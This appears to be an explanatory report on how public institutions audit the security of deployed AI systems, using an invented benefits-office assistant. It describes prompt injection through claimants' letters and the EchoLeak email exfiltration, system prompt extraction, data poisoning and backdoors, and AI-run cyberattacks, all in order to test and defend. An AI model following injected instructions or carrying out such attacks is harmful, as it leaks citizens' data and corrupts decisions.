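# In-house security audits of AI systems in public institutions, and the secrecy of source code

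## What an AI security audit is, and what counts as source code

A security audit of an AI system is a planned examination of whether the system resists misuse and attack. Auditors judge the system against stated criteria and record their findings. Here, "AI system" means the whole deployed service, which consists of a trained model and its code, data, settings and connections. An audit is in-house if employees of the institution that runs the system carry it out. Anyone else who audits the system, such as a hired firm or a civic group, is an external auditor.

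Public institutions have more and more AI systems to examine. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre found in its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) that adoption there is early but accelerating. Three-quarters of the public bodies that answered its survey had AI policies and some basic security controls, but only twelve people replied, so the figure is rough.

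A public institution may have its own staff audit an AI system and refuse to show outsiders the source code, arguing that disclosure would help attackers or infringe a supplier's intellectual property. To judge that refusal, readers need to know what the source code is, which parts of the system are not source code, and what an auditor would do with each.

### An invented benefits office

This report will return to the following invented example. A regional benefits office gives its caseworkers an AI assistant. A claimant uploads a letter and some payslips. The assistant reads the case file, searches the office's internal guidance for the rules that apply, and drafts a decision, which a caseworker edits and signs. A contractor wrote the application. A large technology company owns the language model inside it, runs the model in its own data centres, and charges the office by use.

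Nevada has something close to this. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a Google-run tool that the state's employment agency was about to launch in March 2026. The tool reviews the material from an appeals hearing, checks it against state law and drafts a ruling, which a human referee must approve. In tests on old appeals it sometimes cited the wrong law or missed documents, but the agency's director said these faults had been fixed. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), a promotional award entry by the agency, Nevada DETR, stresses that referees keep full authority over every decision. Their authority matters for security as well as fairness, because an attacker who manipulates a draft ruling can change the decision only if the referee fails to notice.

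### The parts of the system

| Part | In the benefits office | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The contractor's program, which fetches files, assembles the model's input and saves drafts | The contractor or the office, depending on the contract |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds | The model's supplier |
| Training data | The text on which the supplier trained the model | The model's supplier |
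| Prompts and settings | Standing instructions to the model, access rights, search limits | The office, the contractor or both |
| Case files and guidance | The documents that the assistant looks up as it works | The office |
| Outside libraries | Ready-made code that the contractor built into the program | Their maintainers, often in public |
| Supplier services | Model hosting, cloud storage, login | The suppliers |
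| Logs | Records of who asked what, which files the assistant opened and what it answered | The office, with some at the suppliers |

Source code is the human-readable instructions of a program. In the benefits office, a few lines of it determine whose files a caseworker may open through the assistant. If those lines search all case files before checking permissions, the model may process a medical letter from a file the caseworker isn't allowed to open. This mistake is in the source code, so examining the model's weights would not reveal it.

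Weights differ from source code in that nobody wrote them line by line, and a public office that rents its model has usually never had a copy of them. Nevada is typical. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that the state is using a Google cloud service to connect an existing generative model, rather than a newly trained one, to a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals. The system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The contract denies Google access to personally identifiable information from the hearings, and the state controls the encryption keys.

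Prompts are hard to classify. "Never approve a claim without proof of address" is an English sentence, yet it directs the assistant much as a line of code would. In this report, prompts count as settings and not as source code, so an office could hand over its entire program and still withhold the instructions that shape every draft. Prompts are also hard to keep secret. NCSC-IE recounts how a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by typing a suitable prompt.

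Libraries, supplier services and logs involve people the office may never deal with directly. In 2024 attackers exploited vulnerabilities (weaknesses that let an attacker make a system do what it should not) in Ray, an open-source framework that many AI companies use. They ran their own code on the affected machines and stole proprietary data. Suppliers' support staff may hold login rights to the office's system. Logs are an auditor's best record of what happened, but they can also contain citizens' data, which makes them a target for theft.

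Many attacks exploit several parts of a system at once. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, let an attacker send a victim an email containing instructions for the assistant. When Copilot later retrieved the email to answer an ordinary question, it collected private information from earlier chats and sent it to the attacker's servers. This is an example of prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. In the benefits office, the claimant's letter could contain such instructions. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content, the code puts the letter and the office's instructions into the same input, and the settings determine what the assistant can reach or send. An auditor who sees only the model, the code or the settings would have trouble explaining the failure, and even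 more trouble saying where to fix it.

### How an audit differs from a test or a certificate

The standard definition of an audit, given in the glossary entry *audit* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering evidence and judging objectively how far it meets the criteria. For the benefits office, one criterion might be that no caseworker can use the assistant to open a file from another district. The auditor would then read the access lists and the code that enforces them, try to break the rule, check the logs for past violations, and record the findings. According to NIST's *security audit*, the job also includes detecting breaches and recommending changes.

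A penetration test is a narrower exercise in which the tester attacks the system, with permission, to see whether it can be breached. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the method as using "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The NCSC also runs a scheme under which approved companies test public bodies. The UK government guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing* distinguishes these tests from vulnerability assessments, which look for potential weaknesses without establishing how easy they are to exploit. It requires frequent use of both while a service is being built.

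Penetration testers sometimes work with inside knowledge of a system. NIST's *penetration testing* gives seven definitions, and in one of them assessors use all available documentation, including source code. An office that tells its own testers to work this way concedes that the code helps them find vulnerabilities.

Red teaming is defined even more loosely. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined it for AI as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", and counted discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour among the flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that practitioners disagree on its scope and on how to assess the results, and mentions a concern that some of it is done for show. According to *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a red-team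 scenario becomes a penetration-test finding once testers show a feasible route for an attacker and tie the resulting behaviour to a failure of the system's intended function. An audit should therefore record a security finding if a sentence hidden in a payslip makes the assistant draft an approval for an ineligible claimant, whereas coaxing it into writing a rude letter is a red-team result.

A certificate is a statement that a product or an organisation met a given standard at a given time. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) explains that under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems, among which it includes social welfare systems, need a conformity assessment and a CE label before they go on the market. An independent "notified body" carries out the assessment only in certain cases. Ireland expects to have certification against a general cybersecurity framework, CyFun,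 in 2027. A certificate shows which standard applied and that the system passed, but rarely what the assessor examined. It can also become outdated, because new vulnerabilities can appear after deployment as suppliers update models and the models process new data.

### Who does the auditing

Two quite different groups of employees can carry out an in-house audit. The distinction comes from the Three Lines Model, which divides responsibility inside an organisation. *Applying the Three Lines Model In the Public Sector*, by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, and INTOSAI, the international organisation of state audit offices, adapts the model to government. The first line is the staff who deliver the service. The second is specialists in matters such as cybersecurity and legal compliance, who support and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which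 is independent of management and reports to the governing body. The IIA revised the model in July 2026 but kept this core (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

In the benefits office, the security team grants access rights, configures the defences and watches the logs. It knows the system better than anyone, but when it tests the assistant it is largely testing its own work. The internal audit unit does not run the defences, and it reports its findings to the board. A security engineer who moves into that unit cannot immediately audit the defences objectively, because the IIA's standards treat auditors' objectivity as impaired if they were responsible for the activity within the previous year. Internal auditors still need to understand security, and since February 2026 the IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025) has set a baseline for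 how they assess it.

External auditors differ in whom they work for and what powers they have. A hired firm works for the office under contract. This report counts it as external because the office does not employ its staff, although NIST's note on the word "audit" classes work by an outside party on the organisation's behalf as internal. A state audit office answers to the public and to parliament. Regulators check compliance with the law. Researchers and civic groups have no official standing and usually no powers, and nobody has to act on a report from, for example, a claimants' association. According to the IIA and INTOSAI, managers may decide whether to act on an internal auditor's recommendations, whereas corrections from official external auditors are mostly mandatory, sometimes backed by penalties.

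These auditors also tend to see different things, and three terms describe what an institution lets them see:

- Black-box access is permission to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- White-box access is permission to inspect the model's internals, including its weights.
- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, documentation, data, deployment details and earlier test results.

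The terms follow Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, but usage varies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code in white-box access. A contract that promises "white-box access" could therefore mean the weights, the code or both, and should specify which.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) includes a table of the access each group usually gets, with white-box access for internal teams, intermediate access for trusted third parties, and only black-box access for researchers and civic groups. This pattern fits a company auditing a model it built, but it fits the benefits office poorly. The office's own auditors can read the prompts, the logs and, if the contract allows, the contractor's code, but the rented model is as much a black box to them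 as it is to a claimant. The office can therefore withhold mostly outside-the-box material from outsiders, and the source code is the most important part of that material.

### Publishing code and showing it

An institution can disclose source code by publishing it or by granting controlled access, and the two are easily confused. Publication makes the code available to everyone, including attackers, and cannot be undone. An institution that grants controlled access shows the code only to named people, under set conditions. For example, an auditor might sign a confidentiality agreement, read the code on a machine in the institution's building and take no copy away. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal safeguards of this kind, some with precedents in other industries.

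More than 40% of US federal AI use cases include custom-developed code, and much of that code is public, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. But a state audit office that wants to examine the benefits assistant is asking for controlled access, not publication. The objection that releasing the code would help attackers therefore doesn't address the auditor's request. The office that runs the assistant may still have reasons to refuse controlled access, such as a contract that forbids it or doubts about the auditor's own security, but those need separate evidence.

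Outsiders can sometimes do part of an audit from documents alone. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security protocols for the Nevada tool and told The Nevada Independent that Google's platform itself was secure. Son was less comfortable with the deployment, because staff might trust the tool's rulings too readily. Such documents describe what the system is supposed to do, but checking that the program does it requires the code, or tests good enough to replace it.

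Suppose the benefits office has its internal auditors examine the assistant. They read the code, attack the system, find some vulnerabilities and report that the contractor has fixed them. The office publishes a one-page summary. A claimants' association asks to have an expert check the work, and the office declines, citing security and the contractor's rights. The auditors may have been careful and honest, but the association cannot know, because only the office can see the evidence. This leaves open how much the audit is worth.

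## How an in-house team audits a deployed AI system, step by step

Suppose the benefits office's internal audit unit examines the assistant a year after launch. The work has eight steps: inventory and scope, threat model, evidence collection, tests, severity rating, remediation, retest and report. Each step uses what the previous one produced, so early mistakes affect later steps. For example, the team won't test a component that is missing from the inventory.

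For AI, this staged method goes back to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. Drawing on audits in aerospace, medical devices and finance, they proposed the five stages of scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, which together make up the audit report. They tried the method on two invented products. One was a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and its audit might lead the company to retrain the model on more varied faces. The other was a screening tool for child abuse. Because an error could separate a family or leave a child in danger, the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

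Raji and colleagues' 2020 method checks a product before launch against the ethical principles of the company building it. The benefits office's auditors are checking the security of an assistant that is already drafting decisions on real claims. They have logs of real use, which don't exist before a launch, but they also depend on a rented model that the supplier can change after the tests. A security audit also confirms that the fixes work, whereas the 2020 method ends with a plan for reducing the risks.

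### The published criteria

Raji and colleagues used an organisation's own AI principles as the audit criteria because more formal standards were lacking. Security auditors now have several to choose from. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a European standard with almost the same provisions, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. The UK government plans to update its code to match, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

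Auditors need to distinguish requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should") in these two documents. Whoever runs a system is required to log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs and using independent security testers are only recommended. An office could therefore meet every logging requirement without anyone ever reading the logs. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how to comply, including for a council whose chatbot handles planning applications. It deliberately leaves out how to verify compliance, which ETSI covers in a separate specification.

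In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) present a framework for security assessors from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. The framework divides a system into four parts (environment, AI platform, model and data) and matches each threat to security controls from NIST's general catalogue, 100 of which it marks as potentially affected by AI. It also supplies interview questions and describes the risk that remains once the controls are in place. For prompt injection, Kressel and colleagues concede that controls have limited effect, because the injected instructions can arrive from any data source that the organisation doesn't control.

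NIST's material for AI is mostly in draft. Its *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, classifies attacks and mitigations. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on agentic systems, which take actions as well as producing text. A planned set of controls for generative AI would be most useful to the benefits office, but NIST does not expect to finalise the series it belongs to until 2027 (*Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, 2026). That project has been renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because a September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Auditors who search only for the old term may miss new documents.

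OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, keeps lists of common vulnerabilities. Its best-known list for language models is a top ten, and the 2025 edition is still current. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* maps 51 vulnerabilities of generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks.

| Source | What an auditor of the benefits assistant would examine |
|---|---|
| UK government and ETSI | Whether the office and the contractor keep an inventory, update the threat model, limit permissions, test before deployment, document prompts and keep logs |
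| Kressel and colleagues | Whether specific controls work in each of the four parts of the system, and whether the office or a supplier is responsible for them |
| NIST, profile | Whether the office's general cybersecurity work also covers the assistant |
| Hamin | Which attacks are possible, given what an attacker wants, knows and can do |
| OWASP | Whether the test plan omits a known vulnerability, and which control addresses it |

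For an office with one assistant and a small audit unit, the ETSI provisions are a sensible set of criteria, and SAFE-AI is the best source of questions. The NIST and OWASP lists are more useful for finding gaps in a finished test plan. A team that uses several frameworks doesn't necessarily have to collect the same evidence separately for each one. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that ETSI has mapped its requirements to the NIST profile and to Singapore's guidelines.

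### Inventory and scope

The auditors start with the contract, the contractor's diagram of the system, the cloud bills and conversations with staff. They use these to compile an inventory of every component, with its version, owner and connections. They also write a scope statement, which sets out the criteria, what the audit will leave out, and why.

Inventories are often incomplete because people list only what they remember buying. In the benefits office, the auditors compare the contractor's diagram with the cloud bills and find a second copy of the assistant that the contractor had unintentionally left off the diagram. The contractor built it for a pilot and never switched it off, and it still has access to real case files.

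Scope statements tend to fail where they should cover the supplier's part of the system. Auditors may be tempted to exclude the model because the office cannot inspect the supplier's data centres. Kressel and colleagues instead treat most controls on an AI service as shared, and have assessors determine how responsibility is divided between the service's user and its provider. For example, the supplier might protect the servers while the office decides who gets an account. Unless the auditors write down this division, each side can assume that the other is responsible.

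### The threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack the system, what they want, and how they might do it. The auditors build it from the inventory, published lists of attacks, past incidents and interviews with caseworkers. It gives them a ranked list of things to test.

A claimant might want an undeserved approval and can upload any document. An organised fraud ring wants many such approvals and has the resources to experiment. A caseworker might be curious about a neighbour's file, and a former employee of the contractor might still have a working login. Kressel and colleagues add accidents, which can do the same damage as attacks. To find less obvious routes to harm, the auditors can use failure modes and effects analysis, a technique that Raji and colleagues borrowed from safety engineering. They go through the components one at a time, asking how each could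 fail and what would happen next.

Auditors get threat models wrong when they copy them from a general list. The ETSI standard gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples of attacks that a threat model should address. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer sensitive information from its training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in that data. Both would matter a great deal if the office had trained a model on its claimants' files, but it rents a general model, so prompt injection is the more pressing danger. The standard mentions prompt injection in its introduction but not among those examples.

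The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to revisit the threat model whenever they introduce or change a setting. For example, if the office lets the assistant read emails as well as uploaded letters, attackers gain a new route even though the AI model hasn't changed.

### Collecting evidence

Once they have the list of tests, the auditors collect the source code, prompts, settings, access lists, logs, contracts and any test results the suppliers will share. They also interview the people who run the system. They compile the evidence in an indexed file that records the exact version of the code, the prompts and the model. Without those version numbers, nobody could later repeat a test or tell whether a changed result came from a fix or from a new model.

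Documentation is usually the weak point here. Some documents describe the intended system instead of the one in use, and others are missing. ETSI recommends that developers keep a log of changes to the prompts. Staff in the benefits office have edited the assistant's standing instructions directly in a settings page, and nobody can say what the instructions were in March.

Raji and colleagues also ran into missing documents, and suggested that either the product team or the auditors write them afterwards. That helps the next audit more than the present one. Auditors should label an account written months after a decision as a recollection, because it is evidence of what people remember.

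### Ordinary software checks

Most of the assistant is ordinary software, and an attacker who has the password to the case-file database does not need to trick the language model. The auditors therefore begin with the checks they would make on any system.

| Check | What the auditors do | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | Compare accounts with current staff and duties, then log in as a caseworker and try to open another district's file | A login that still works for someone who left the contractor last year |
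| Secrets in code | Search the code and all its earlier versions for passwords and access keys | A database password that a programmer deleted from the current version but not from the history |
| Libraries | List every outside library with its version and compare it with public records of vulnerabilities | An outdated program for reading PDF files |
| Network | Try to reach each component from machines that should have no access | The forgotten pilot copy, open to the whole office network |
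| Logging | Perform a known series of actions and look for them in the logs | A record of the caseworker's question but not of the files that the assistant opened to answer it |

Automated tools can do much of this, but their output needs checking. A scanner may report two hundred outdated libraries when the assistant uses only three of them in a way an attacker could exploit. If the auditors pass on the raw list, the contractor will spend weeks on harmless entries and may stop taking the list seriously. The library check also requires the contractor to have a complete list of its software components, and Kressel and colleagues note that such lists are not yet widely used.

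### Checks particular to AI

The remaining tests cover what the model reads, what it might reveal and what it can do. The auditors run them on a separate copy of the assistant with invented claimants, because a successful attack on the live system could expose real people's data. The copy needs the same permissions as the original, or the results will be misleading.

To test for prompt injection through documents, the auditors write pairs of claimants' letters that are identical except that one contains an instruction to the assistant. They upload both, request a draft decision for each, and compare the drafts. Before starting, they define what counts as a successful attack, such as a draft that recommends approval for an ineligible claimant or leaves out a relevant fact. They vary the wording and position of the instruction, and include text that the software can read but a caseworker cannot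 see. A common mistake is to type the instructions into the chat box instead, which tests whether a caseworker can misuse the assistant but not whether a claimant can.

A claimant can also deceive the assistant without giving it any instructions, by altering a figure on a payslip so that the software misreads it. Kressel and colleagues call this content manipulation, treat it as a separate threat, and suggest that people check at least a sample of the documents. The auditors can test for it by comparing the figures in the drafts with those on a set of doctored payslips.

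**Poisoned data.** An attacker poisons data by inserting false or malicious material that the system will later rely on. For the benefits assistant, the attacker could target the model's training data or the office's library of guidance. The auditors cannot inspect the training data, so they ask the supplier where it came from and what checks it made. Even the supplier may not know of a problem. The ETSI standard warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Backdoors planted in a model are even harder to find, because they stay hidden until a particular input triggers them.

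The auditors have access to the guidance library, so they compare its contents with the approved originals and list everyone who can edit it. They also add a false rule, such as a higher income limit, to the test copy and check whether anyone reviews the change before the assistant starts to apply it.

To test for **leakage of personal data**, the auditors place a nonsense word in an invented claimant's file in one district, then log in as a caseworker from another district and ask questions that should not lead to that file. If the word appears in an answer, the system has leaked data. They also check the search records, because the model may have received the file even if the word doesn't appear in an answer. In the benefits office, the model did receive the file, because the contractor's code searches with the assistant's own account and checks the caseworker's permissions only afterwards.

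The auditors also need to know whether the supplier trains its model on the office's data. Kressel and colleagues reason that a model that runs locally and does not change after it processes sensitive information cannot leak that information later. If the model does change, the organisation has to treat it as sensitive. With a rented model, the data may also remain in the supplier's logs, so the auditors check the contract for how long the supplier keeps its logs.

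**Model theft.** An attacker can steal a model by copying its weights, or imitate it by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. The benefits office has no copy of the weights to lose, so this check is short. The auditors send a burst of requests from one test account to see whether the system slows or blocks them and whether anyone notices. A rate limit is still worth having because it also stops an attacker from running up the office's bill. Theft would be much more serious if the office had its own model for detecting fraud, because fraudsters with a good imitation could practise on it until their claims passed.

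**Excessive permissions for tools.** The auditors list every action the assistant can take outside the conversation, such as searching files or saving drafts, and compare the list with what its job requires. Both ETSI and Kressel and colleagues want permissions limited to what is necessary. In the benefits assistant, the auditors find a tool for sending emails, left over from the pilot. The tool becomes dangerous when combined with prompt injection, because instructions in a claimant's letter could make the assistant email someone else's file to an outside address, much as EchoLeak exploited Copilot.

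Permissions are easier to test conclusively than the model's behaviour. The auditors can bypass the model, log in with the assistant's account and try to send an email. If the account lacks permission and the assistant has no other account, no wording in a letter can make the assistant send an email.

### Rating and fixing the findings

The auditors next rate each confirmed finding by how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Raji and colleagues used the same two factors for ethical risks, which they sorted into high, mid and low. In the benefits office, the most important findings look like this:

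| Finding | Rating and reason | Fix | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search covers all districts' files | High: it can expose medical records without any attack | Search with the caseworker's own access rights | Search again for the planted word from another district |
| Instructions in a letter change the draft | High: any claimant can try it | Remove invisible text and mark claimants' documents as untrusted | Try 300 new letters |
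| The assistant can send emails | High in combination with prompt injection, otherwise low | Remove the tool and the account's right to send email | Try to send an email from the assistant's account |
| A database password is in the code's history | High: everyone who has ever had the code may know it | Change the password | Try the old password |

Auditors get ratings wrong when they consider each finding in isolation, as the email tool shows, or assume that a caseworker will notice every manipulated draft. The ETSI standard requires an organisation that relies on human oversight to control a risk to build and verify technical measures that support that oversight. The auditors can measure the oversight by mixing 20 manipulated drafts into a practice session. If the caseworkers catch 14, their review reduces the risk considerably, but missing the other six could still make the attack worthwhile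 for a fraud ring.

The ranked findings become a remediation plan, with a named person and a date for each fix. Some problems cannot be fully fixed. The office cannot retrain the supplier's model, and marking a document as untrusted makes injection harder but not impossible. In such cases, a senior manager should accept the remaining risk in writing. The ETSI standard also requires developers to tell the operator about threats they cannot resolve, and the operator to tell the users. The contractor would have to warn the office, and the office its caseworkers, that a claimant's letter may still influence a draft.

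Fixes often fail because the contractor corrects the reported example but not its cause. If the auditors report six letters that manipulated the system, a programmer can block just the sentences in those six. Deleting an exposed password from the code's history without changing it is a similar mistake, since anyone who has already copied the password can still log in.

### The retest, and what 300 clean attempts prove

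The auditors retest the fixed system by repeating the six attack letters that worked and trying 300 new ones, because the contractor may have tuned the defences to the old set. They also rerun the ordinary tests in case a fix has broken something else. The retest leads to a decision on whether each finding is closed, still open, or accepted as a remaining risk. The simplest way for this step to fail is for the office to skip it and close a finding because the contractor reports that the work is done.

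Suppose that none of the 300 new letters changes a draft. The attack might still have a low success rate that the auditors were lucky not to see. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

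Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 clean attempts, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditors would need 3,000 clean attempts.

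The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the auditors drew them at random from a larger pool of possible letters. Test sets often don't meet these assumptions. If the auditors wrote ten different instructions and pasted each into 30 letters, and an instruction either works everywhere or nowhere, they have made only ten independent attempts. The upper bound is then about 26%.

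Even a random test set gives no such assurance against an attacker who adapts. If exactly one of 10,000 possible instructions works, a random choice succeeds 0.01% of the time, far below the auditors' bound, and 300 random attempts would miss the working instruction 97% of the time. But an attacker who finds it will put it in every letter from then on and succeed nearly every time. The office needs to know how hard it is to find a working instruction, which the auditors' estimate of the random success rate doesn't measure.

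Finding one may not be very hard. An attacker can try an instruction, see how the model responds and improve the wording. The office would probably notice hundreds of strange letters, but its model is a commercial service, so a fraud ring could rent the same model and practise unseen. Even without improving the wording, someone who makes 300 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The auditors used the same equation to calculate their bound.

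The auditors can adapt too. They give skilled testers a description of the defences and a fixed time, say five days, to refine their attacks after each failure. If two testers who know the defences fail for five days, the auditors can't turn that into a percentage, but it is better evidence about a determined attacker than another 300 random letters. A more skilled or patient team might still succeed.

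The team should also assume that some attack will eventually work and test what it could achieve. After the fixes, a manipulated assistant can read only the files that the caseworker could already open, and it cannot send emails. The code and access rights enforce these limits, so they hold however persuasive the letter is. The assistant can still produce a wrong draft, and the office depends on its caseworkers and logs to catch it. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, building on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating for AI systems. The team should therefore keep checking the system after the retest.

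### The report

Finally, the auditors turn the evidence, ratings and retest results into a report for the board. Raji and colleagues recommended a file from which a reader could reconstruct the key decisions, modelled on the files medical device makers keep. For the benefits office, this means recording the versions tested, the methods, every finding and its current state, the risks managers accepted, and anything the auditors could not examine. The full report would help an attacker, so the office has reason to restrict it and publish a shorter version.

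Audit reports often become inaccurate when they are shortened. "No serious vulnerabilities remain" is a much stronger claim than the tests support. An accurate summary would state that 300 new letters produced no manipulated drafts on a named version of the system, that testers who knew the defences had five days, and that nobody inspected the supplier's training data. Raji and colleagues warn that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that their work can turn into reputation management. Reporting the numbers makes it harder for this to happen unnoticed. If the office's one-page summary leaves them out, the claimants' association cannot tell how many letters the auditors tried.

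## How often to audit, and what should trigger an extra audit

In the benefits office's retest of one named version of the assistant, none of 300 new letters manipulated a draft. If the supplier replaces the model a week later, that result applies to a system the office no longer runs. The office therefore has to decide when to audit again. It can audit at fixed intervals or after changes, or run automated checks all the time.

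Most organisations audit at fixed intervals. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice as yearly audits for high-risk areas and gaps of up to three years for low-risk ones. Quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries, because each one takes weeks of work from the auditors and the staff they interview. An audit triggered by a change or an incident is narrower, and Gomez and colleagues expect it to take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance.

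Continuous checks are programs that test or monitor the system without an auditor. In the benefits office, a script could log in every night as a caseworker, search for the nonsense word planted in another district's file, and try to send an email from the assistant's account. Setting up these checks takes money and specialist skill, and somebody has to respond when one fails. In Ireland, NCSC-IE found that few of the public bodies it surveyed had any monitoring specific to AI.

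An office can use different methods for different parts of an audit, because some findings stay valid longer than others. Gomez and colleagues, who write about companies that develop AI, judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, findings about the surrounding systems more slowly, and findings about governance slowest of all. The same order makes sense for an office that rents its model. Checking once a year who is allowed to accept a risk is probably enough, but a result about prompt injection may no longer hold after the next model update.

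### Changes that make an old audit out of date

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat first |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model version | The new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored | The letter tests, with old and new letters |
| The office connects a new data source, such as emails | Attackers gain another place to put instructions, and the search may reach more files | The threat model, then injection and leakage tests through the new source |
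| The assistant gains a tool, such as one for changing payment dates | An attacker who could previously only distort a draft may now be able to cause an action | Attempts at forbidden actions, and the ratings of all open findings |
| Someone edits the standing instructions (the system prompt) | The edit may remove a warning that the defences relied on | The letter tests, after a comparison with the last recorded wording |
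| Someone discovers a new vulnerability or attack technique | The system is the same, but attackers know more | A search of the inventory for the affected component, then a trial of the technique |

A new tool also affects risks that managers have already accepted. Suppose a senior manager accepted some remaining risk of prompt injection because a caseworker reads every draft. If the assistant can later change payment dates by itself, an attack could cause harm before a caseworker has a chance to stop it. The auditors should reopen the decision even though the vulnerability hasn't changed.

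The office may not notice some of these changes. A supplier can update a model without changing its name, and the office's own staff have already edited the standing instructions without keeping a record. To detect such changes, the office could send the assistant the same 50 invented letters every night and record how often it recommends approval. A model can answer the same letter differently each time, so a single different draft means little, but a sudden shift in the approval rate is a reason to investigate.

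A change in what attackers can do won't appear in the office's records. Gomez and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic, which reported in August 2025 that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. A threat model from that summer would have been out of date within three months, even if nobody had changed the system.

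Some changes don't need a full audit. After correcting a spelling mistake in the standing instructions, the office doesn't need to interview the caseworkers again, but rerunning the letter tests automatically takes little effort. The office should decide in advance which tests follow which kind of change, because a team in a hurry to launch a new feature is likely to call the change minor.

### How long a vulnerability lasts

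Suppose the office audits every *T* months, each audit finds a given vulnerability with probability *p*, and repair takes *R* months after discovery. If the vulnerability is equally likely to appear at any time between two audits, the average wait until the next audit is *T*/2.

That audit may miss it. If every audit has the same independent chance *p* of finding it, the average number of audits needed is 1/*p*. The first comes after *T*/2 on average, and each of the remaining 1/*p* − 1 adds another *T*. The mean time to discovery is therefore

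*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

and the mean life of the vulnerability, including repair, is

*T*(1/*p* − 1/2) + *R*

| Schedule | Chance of finding the vulnerability each time | Mean life |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 0.5 | 18 months plus repair |
| Yearly audit | 0.8 | 9 months plus repair |
| Monthly check | 0.5 | 1.5 months plus repair |
| Monthly check | 0.2 | 4.5 months plus repair |

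On these figures, even a weak monthly check does better than a good yearly audit. But if the contractor takes three months to make repairs, monthly checks with *p* = 0.5 give a mean life of 4.5 months, and weekly checks reduce it only to about 3.3. The office would then gain more from faster repairs than from more frequent checks.

The formula assumes that vulnerabilities appear at random times, that audits take no time, that every repair works, and that nobody finds the vulnerability by other means. The first assumption fits AI systems badly, because changes to the system introduce many of the vulnerabilities. An audit straight after a change finds such a vulnerability almost at once with probability *p*, and only the ones it misses are left for the yearly audits. With *p* = 0.5, adding that audit cuts the mean time to discovery for these vulnerabilities from 18 months to 9.

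The assumption that audits are independent causes a larger error. A team that missed a vulnerability once is likely to miss it again, because it brings the same skills and test plan. Suppose half of all vulnerabilities are easy, with a 90% chance of discovery at each audit, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average chance of discovery is still 50%. But nine out of ten vulnerabilities that survive the first audit are hard ones, so the second audit finds only 18% of the survivors on average. With yearly audits, the mean time to discovery rises from 18 months to about 61.

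If the team has no test for some kind of vulnerability, *p* is zero and no schedule will help. This is the main weakness of automated checks. A script that catches a fifth of vulnerabilities probably catches the same fifth every month, so the 4.5 months in the table would be much too optimistic. Frequent checks are best at catching known problems that return. To find unfamiliar ones, the office needs to change the testers or their methods between audits.

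### The intervals that public bodies must keep

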